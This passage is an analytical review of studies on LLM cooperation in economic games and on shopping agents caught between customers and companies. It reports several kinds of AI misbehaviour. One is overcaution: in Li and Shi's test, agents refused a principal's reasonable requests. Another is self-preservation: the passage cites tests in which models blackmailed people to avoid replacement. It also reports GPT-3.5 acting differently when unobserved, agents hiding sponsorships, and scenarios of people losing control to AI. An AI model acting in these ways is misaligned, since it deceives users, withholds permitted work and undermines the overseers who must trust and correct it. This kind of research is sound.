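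The findings also changed. In the first version, Phelps and Russell reported that most characters failed to adapt properly to their partner. Some cooperated more with defectors than with cooperators, the opposite of reciprocity. The ruthless trader cooperated in 28% of rounds with partners who always defected and 1% with partners who always cooperated. An "ethical investor", from a mixed-motive group that they later dropped, cooperated in 94% of rounds with the defectors and 51% with the cooperators.

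Improvements to the model cannot fully explain the later result, because the March release, the only one that existed in May 2023, reciprocated when the researchers retested it for the revised paper. The new prompts are a likelier cause. The original prompts always called cooperation "green" and defection "blue", whereas the new ones shuffled the labels and ordering, so a quirk of one wording could no longer affect every game. If so, the first result was partly due to how the prompts were worded.

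*Journal of Physics: Complexity* published the study in March 2025, with the same averages and the same verdicts on the ten hypotheses. In this version, Phelps and Russell also address the objection that their instructions conflicted with some of the characters, such as the selfless philanthropist. They had told every character in the Prisoner's Dilemma that the object was to earn as much money as possible, and every character in the Dictator Game to earn money for themselves. They replied that they needed identical instructions so that any difference between groups would come from the descriptions, and that earning money is the basic instruction of all economic games.

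This is a fair defence of the ranking, but a weaker one of the averages themselves, because an altruist who gives away 44% might have a limited grasp of altruism or might be compromising sensibly between conflicting orders. Running the same games without the instruction would help to distinguish these explanations.

A more serious problem is that the researchers used the Prisoner's Dilemma for repeated play and the Dictator Game for one-shot play. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma can benefit a player if the partner responds, but a donor in the Dictator Game gets nothing back. The scales also differ, since two players who share the gains equally by cooperating throughout score 1.00 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while an equal split in the Dictator Game scores 0.50. The lower Dictator Game scores are therefore not evidence that repetition encourages cooperation. A single round of the Prisoner's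 Dilemma would have been the natural comparison.

The large number of games also makes the evidence about altruism or selfishness look broader than it is, because each idea was represented by only three descriptions. The statistical model accounted for differences between the 450 participants, but not separately for differences between the 15 descriptions. Those differences could be large. In the first version's mixed-motive group, the pragmatic manager cooperated with constant defectors about half as often as the ethical investor did. Three other descriptions of altruists might have produced a noticeably different average.

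### Cooperation in later models

GPT-3.5 was already dated when the journal paper appeared, and later models do not all behave as it did. In their review of earlier work, Phelps and Russell describe a 2023 experiment in which Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari changed the story around each game. GPT-3.5's choices shifted with the story, while GPT-4 mostly followed the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 almost always cooperated when the story was about friends and almost never did with other stories. In repeated games, GPT-4 also keeps defecting after its partner defects once. This is still conditional cooperation, but it is much harsher than what GPT-3.5's cooperative characters showed.

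Yuxuan Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether reasoning makes models less cooperative. Some psychologists have found that people who decide quickly tend to cooperate and that deliberation makes them more selfish, though others dispute what this means. Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o to work through its decision step by step, or to reflect on it, in a series of economic games. They also compared models built for reasoning with less deliberative ones. The models that reasoned more acted more selfishly. PsyPost reported the result for a general audience in *Smarter AI models show more selfish behavior*.

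This partly supports Phelps's argument of 2023. Two strong reasoners who both defect earn less than two cooperators would, so better reasoning does not increase their earnings. It is less encouraging for his hope that models would absorb human norms of cooperation, because those norms may weaken as reasoning improves. Phelps and Russell could have looked for the same effect in GPT-3.5, since about half of their participants had to explain each choice. In their main analysis, they treated those explanations as random variation, like the use of capital letters.

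It is harder to say how closely any of this resembles human behaviour. In 2024 Phelps and Russell judged that their characters were about as generous as people in published experiments, but warned that human results depend heavily on the details of the game and that no real person is purely selfish or altruistic. Players can also have the same average rate of cooperation but behave differently, as when one alternates between cooperating and defecting and another cooperates until betrayed. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore follows several open-source models through repeated rounds and compares their patterns of play directly with data from human players.

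## Testing whom a shopping agent serves, 2023 and after

### One model for millions of people

Phelps and Ranson's July 2023 study, *Of Models and Tin Men*, takes its title from Michael Frayn's novel *The Tin Men* (1965). In the passage they quote, a character called Macintosh is trying to build a machine that behaves ethically on a sinking raft. Samaritan II refuses to throw itself overboard to save a sandbag, so both sink. Macintosh corrects this fault, without consulting the other passengers, by building Samaritan III, which keeps the raft afloat by pushing the simpler organism overboard.

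Phelps and Ranson similarly complained that researchers often describe AI alignment as a problem between one designer and one machine. In practice, a model aligned with the judgements of a small group of raters has to serve millions of people with other values. They concluded that conflict between a model and some of its users is unavoidable, even with training. They proposed managing it as employers manage staff who don't share all their goals, by offering incentives and reducing the information asymmetry between the two sides.

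"Unavoidable" is too strong if a developer can train a model to find out what each user wants and then do it. Conflict would remain over requests that the developer forbids or that harm someone else, and in many of those cases most people would want the model to resist. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) also denies that the conflict is inherent. An employee brings values to the job, but in LaCroix's view an AI system has only the objectives people gave it, and a mismatch arises because nobody can specify those objectives completely. LaCroix agrees with Phelps on the larger point that a model can do exactly what one group wants and still be misaligned for another.

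### The film and the car

Phelps and Ranson tested whether such conflicts occur by setting up a shopping agent that had to buy one of two products for a customer and explain the choice. They prompted the agent to act in the customer's best interests but also to represent a company, whose values they described. One product suited the customer better and the other suited the company.

In the film scenario, the customer wanted to rent a Nazi propaganda film but would settle for a romantic comedy. The company was OpenAI, and the agent had to follow its ethical guidelines. This scenario was the control, because OpenAI had already trained its models to follow similar guidelines. In the car scenario, the customer preferred an electric car for environmental reasons but would consider others. The company was Shell, and the prompt gave the agent a strong commitment to fossil fuels and to Shell's profits.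 The agent could buy a Tesla for $40,000 or a Porsche Cayenne for $50,000.

The researchers also varied whether the company, the customer, both or neither would read the agent's explanation. Two scenarios, two models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), two temperatures and four audiences make 32 combinations. The researchers ran each 30 times, for 960 trials.

In the film scenario, every valid answer followed the company. The paper's text gives this as all 480 trials, but its results table contains only 472 answers, with eight of GPT-3.5's missing. In the car scenario, GPT-4 bought the Porsche in 233 of 240 trials. The seven exceptions all came at the higher temperature, when neither party would read the explanation. GPT-3.5's choice of car depended much more on the audience:

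| Who would read the explanation | Chose the Porsche, temperature 0.2 | Chose the Porsche, temperature 0.6 | Missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company only | 21 of 30 (70%) | 18 of 29 (62%) | 1 |
| Company and customer | 18 of 28 (64%) | 23 of 30 (77%) | 2 |
| Customer only | 0 of 29 (0%) | 0 of 22 (0%) | 9 |
| Neither | 0 of 18 (0%) | 2 of 23 (9%) | 19 |

The missing answers are concentrated in the trials where the company would not see the explanation. A script extracted each choice, so a missing answer could be a refusal or a reply in an unexpected format. Even if all 28 missing answers in the bottom two rows had been for the Porsche, GPT-3.5 would have followed the company in only 25% of the trials in those rows, compared with at least 67% in the top two rows. The difference between the top and bottom rows is therefore reliable, though the near-zero percentages in the bottom rows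 may be too low.

All 960 trials came from two stories, each with one basic wording, and the customer's preferred product was always first on the list. A model that tended to pick the second item would have looked loyal to the company. That tendency can't explain why GPT-3.5 changed its choice with the audience, since the order stayed the same, but it might have inflated GPT-4's score.

### Disloyal or obedient?

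Phelps and Ranson regarded the results as clear evidence of principal-agent conflict. An obvious objection is that the agent was only following instructions, since the prompt for the car scenario described the company's values at length. Phelps and Ranson included that description as a substitute for the long training a developer would have given the model before any customer used it.

Their own results suggest it was a poor substitute. GPT-3.5 followed OpenAI's guidelines regardless of who would read the explanation, probably because real training supported them, but it mostly stopped following Shell's values when Shell would not be reading. The experiment also lacked a version with no company in the prompt, which would have shown what each model bought when it had only the customer to serve.

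It is also unclear whether the principal was the user, as in the paper's argument, or the company, as in the names of the experimental conditions. An agent with two principals who want different things has to disappoint one of them, however loyal it is. The information asymmetry was also slight, because the customer would always learn which product the agent had bought, though not necessarily why.

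GPT-3.5 may have responded to its audience without calculating what it could get away with. The explanation came before the choice on the form, so it was already part of the text when the model chose. A justification addressed to an oil company is likely to favour petrol, which makes the Porsche a more likely choice.

### Is it safer if the agent cares who is watching?

Phelps and Ranson suggested that GPT-3.5's behaviour was a "potential safety advantage", because regulators might be able to influence such a model by requiring more transparency. But telling the agent that the customer would read its explanation did not help the customer. With both temperatures combined, GPT-3.5 chose the Porsche in 66% of valid answers when only the company would read the explanation, and in 71% when the customer would read it too. Keeping the explanation from the company did help the customer.

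The suggestion also conflicts with the experiment's design. If the company's values represent alignment training, GPT-3.5 disregarded its alignment almost every time the company was not expected to look. In this case the result was that a customer got an electric car, but the same behaviour would have been dangerous if the company's values had included a ban on helping with fraud. GPT-4 would presumably have followed the ban, but it might have followed a harmful instruction just as rigidly.

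### Newer agents with divided loyalties

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind of conflict. They had 23 models recommend flights for a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The prompt encouraged but did not require the models to favour these sponsors. Although the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative, 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

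A travel blogger replied in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, on View from the Wing, that this only shows that "LLMs follow instructions", but obedience explains only some of the behaviour. When Wu and colleagues told the models to consider only the customer's interests, many followed the instruction and recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, with extended reasoning switched off, recommended it much less often even when told to favour the company.

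The blogger also pointed out that the cheapest flight is not always the best one, especially for a wealthy traveller. Wu and colleagues partly allowed for this in a follow-up by dividing the ticket price by the customer's wealth. An extra $600 is 30% of the wealth of someone with $2,000, but only 0.3% for someone with $200,000. They also varied the company's commission from 1% to 20%. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but less consistently to the commission. This counts against Phelps's idea that LLMs might respond to incentives, but not decisively, because the money went to the company rather than the model, and many models recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly increase the rate.

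The 2026 experiments also included the information asymmetry that was largely missing in 2023. When a customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. On average, they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. The researchers found no false statements about the flights themselves.

Customers can reduce sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiment with ten open-weight models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. When the user made this request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% among the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. This is better evidence for reducing information asymmetry than anything in Phelps's own experiment. But the request helps only if the customer has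 a better option to compare. In another test, where a user described being in financial distress, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials. Maier and colleagues did not expect price comparison or better-informed users to solve that problem.

In their first attempt, the model that graded the replies ran out of space and returned blank answers, which reduced the measured rate of sponsored recommendations to 4.7%. They had expected about 65%, based on the original results for GPT-3.5.

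In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) gave each agent one principal and an opponent, which avoided the confusion over who the principal is. For example, an agent selling a used car must not reveal the owner's minimum price, however hard the buyer pushes. Of 13 models, nine failed in less than 20% of trials and three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing the principal's reasonable requests. In one of the test's examples of such a refusal, an agent won't summarise its principal's notes because it treats them as secret. Li and Shi tried extra instructions and further training, but changes that reduced leaks tended to increase refusals, and no method did well on both.

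*Loyal Agents* (2026) is also about training, here teaching models to protect a principal's interests and confidential information when other parties apply pressure. Making a model loyal to whoever it represents avoids part of the problem Phelps saw in giving it the values of a few dozen raters, but the developer still has to decide the limits of that loyalty.

### Incentives for software

A sales bonus works because the salesperson wants the money. Phelps and Ranson argued that LLMs can act as if maximising wealth and so might respond to incentives, but left this for later studies. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual remedies will work. Financial rewards might not change how an AI agent pursues a goal, people may be unable to monitor agents that act very quickly and in surprising ways, and it is unclear how anyone could fine or shame a program. Kolt would instead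 make AI agents more visible and assign liability among the people who design, operate and use them, which would apply incentives to parties who clearly respond to them.

A business can also test a model before using it. Economists distinguish adverse selection, in which a principal cannot tell what kind of agent it is hiring, from moral hazard, in which it cannot see what the agent does afterwards. Phelps and Ranson acknowledged that their experiment did not separate the two. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies two standard responses to adverse selection. An organisation can screen a model by investigating it before adoption, or rely on signals, meaning information that the agent's side provides. A business could use Phelps's shopping test for screening, with its own products and policies in the prompt.

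Screening is less useful if the agent behaves differently once at work. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents working together gather information that is hard for the person in charge to observe, and that they may act on it without reporting it. It cites tests by the AI company Anthropic in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

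### Letting regulation and AI evolve together

Phelps and Ranson expected regulation and AI agents to adapt to each other gradually, as predators and prey do. Because AI improves faster than regulators can write rules, they suggested automating the regulator. They based the idea on generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks improve by competing. For example, one network may produce fake photographs while the other learns to tell them from real ones. For AI agents, one network would represent the incentives and the other the agent responding to them.

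This proposal returns to the arms race between auction rules and trading strategies in *Co-Evolution of Auction Mechanisms and Trading Strategies* (Phelps, Parsons and colleagues, 2002), an approach Phelps had given up by 2007. The arms race would be harder to run for AI in general. An auction designer can measure success by the gains from trade, and a network that detects fakes can learn from real photographs. A network that designs incentives would need a measure of a good outcome for society, but Phelps and Ranson themselves wrote that moral decisions have no absolute ground truth. Someone would have to choose the measure, and so decide whose values count. The process would also give the agent network a lot of practice at exploiting rules. Phelps and Ranson left open whether the process would settle into a socially desirable equilibrium.

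### Are smarter agents worse agents?

Phelps also presented the study in a discussion on Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had criticised a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which people gradually lose influence over society to the AI systems they rely on. Hanson saw this as a fear of enormous agency rents, which are gains agents make at their principals' expense. For example, a builder who knows that a job takes two days may get paid for three if the client can only tell that it takes two or three. According to Hanson, economists have not found that smarter agents are worse for their principals, all else equal.

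Hanson's example was a child monarch choosing advisers. The child would not obviously be worse off if the advisers were cleverer. Christiano replied that the child would suffer when a neighbouring king acquired much smarter advisers, because competition would force the child to hand over more and more decisions. He added that standard models assume that both principals and agents are perfectly rational. Hanson answered that some models do limit the principal's rationality, and that these don't show huge extra rents.

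There are good reasons to doubt that the economics transfers easily to AI. Very few models have a principal who is less capable than the agent, and small changes in assumptions can greatly alter the models' results. Most also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. This rules out catastrophic surprises from the start, so these models cannot show that such surprises are unlikely. They usually assume enforceable contracts as well, which may not hold for a very powerful AI system. Christiano's scenario does not need unusually large rents, either. AI systems could accumulate ordinary rents and use them later to gain influence, and the theory measures the size of rents without predicting what agents do with them. Estimating their size may still help. Rents should rise as AI becomes harder to monitor, but competition could reduce them, since copying a program is easier than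 training another employee.

Phelps joined the discussion in response to Hanson's remark that even severe agency problems would not justify trying to solve them long before anyone knew the details. He agreed that evidence was needed and offered the shopping experiment as a start. In that experiment, the more capable GPT-4 served the customer less well than GPT-3.5 but served the company better, so whether this counts against Hanson depends on who is considered the principal. Wu and colleagues found no general trend between model size and treatment of customers. Larger models treated customers considerably better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

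Phelps does not appear to have published the planned follow-ups on incentives and co-evolution. His latest traceable research paper is the cooperation study with Russell, which the journal accepted on 7 January 2025, a year and a half after the shopping experiment.
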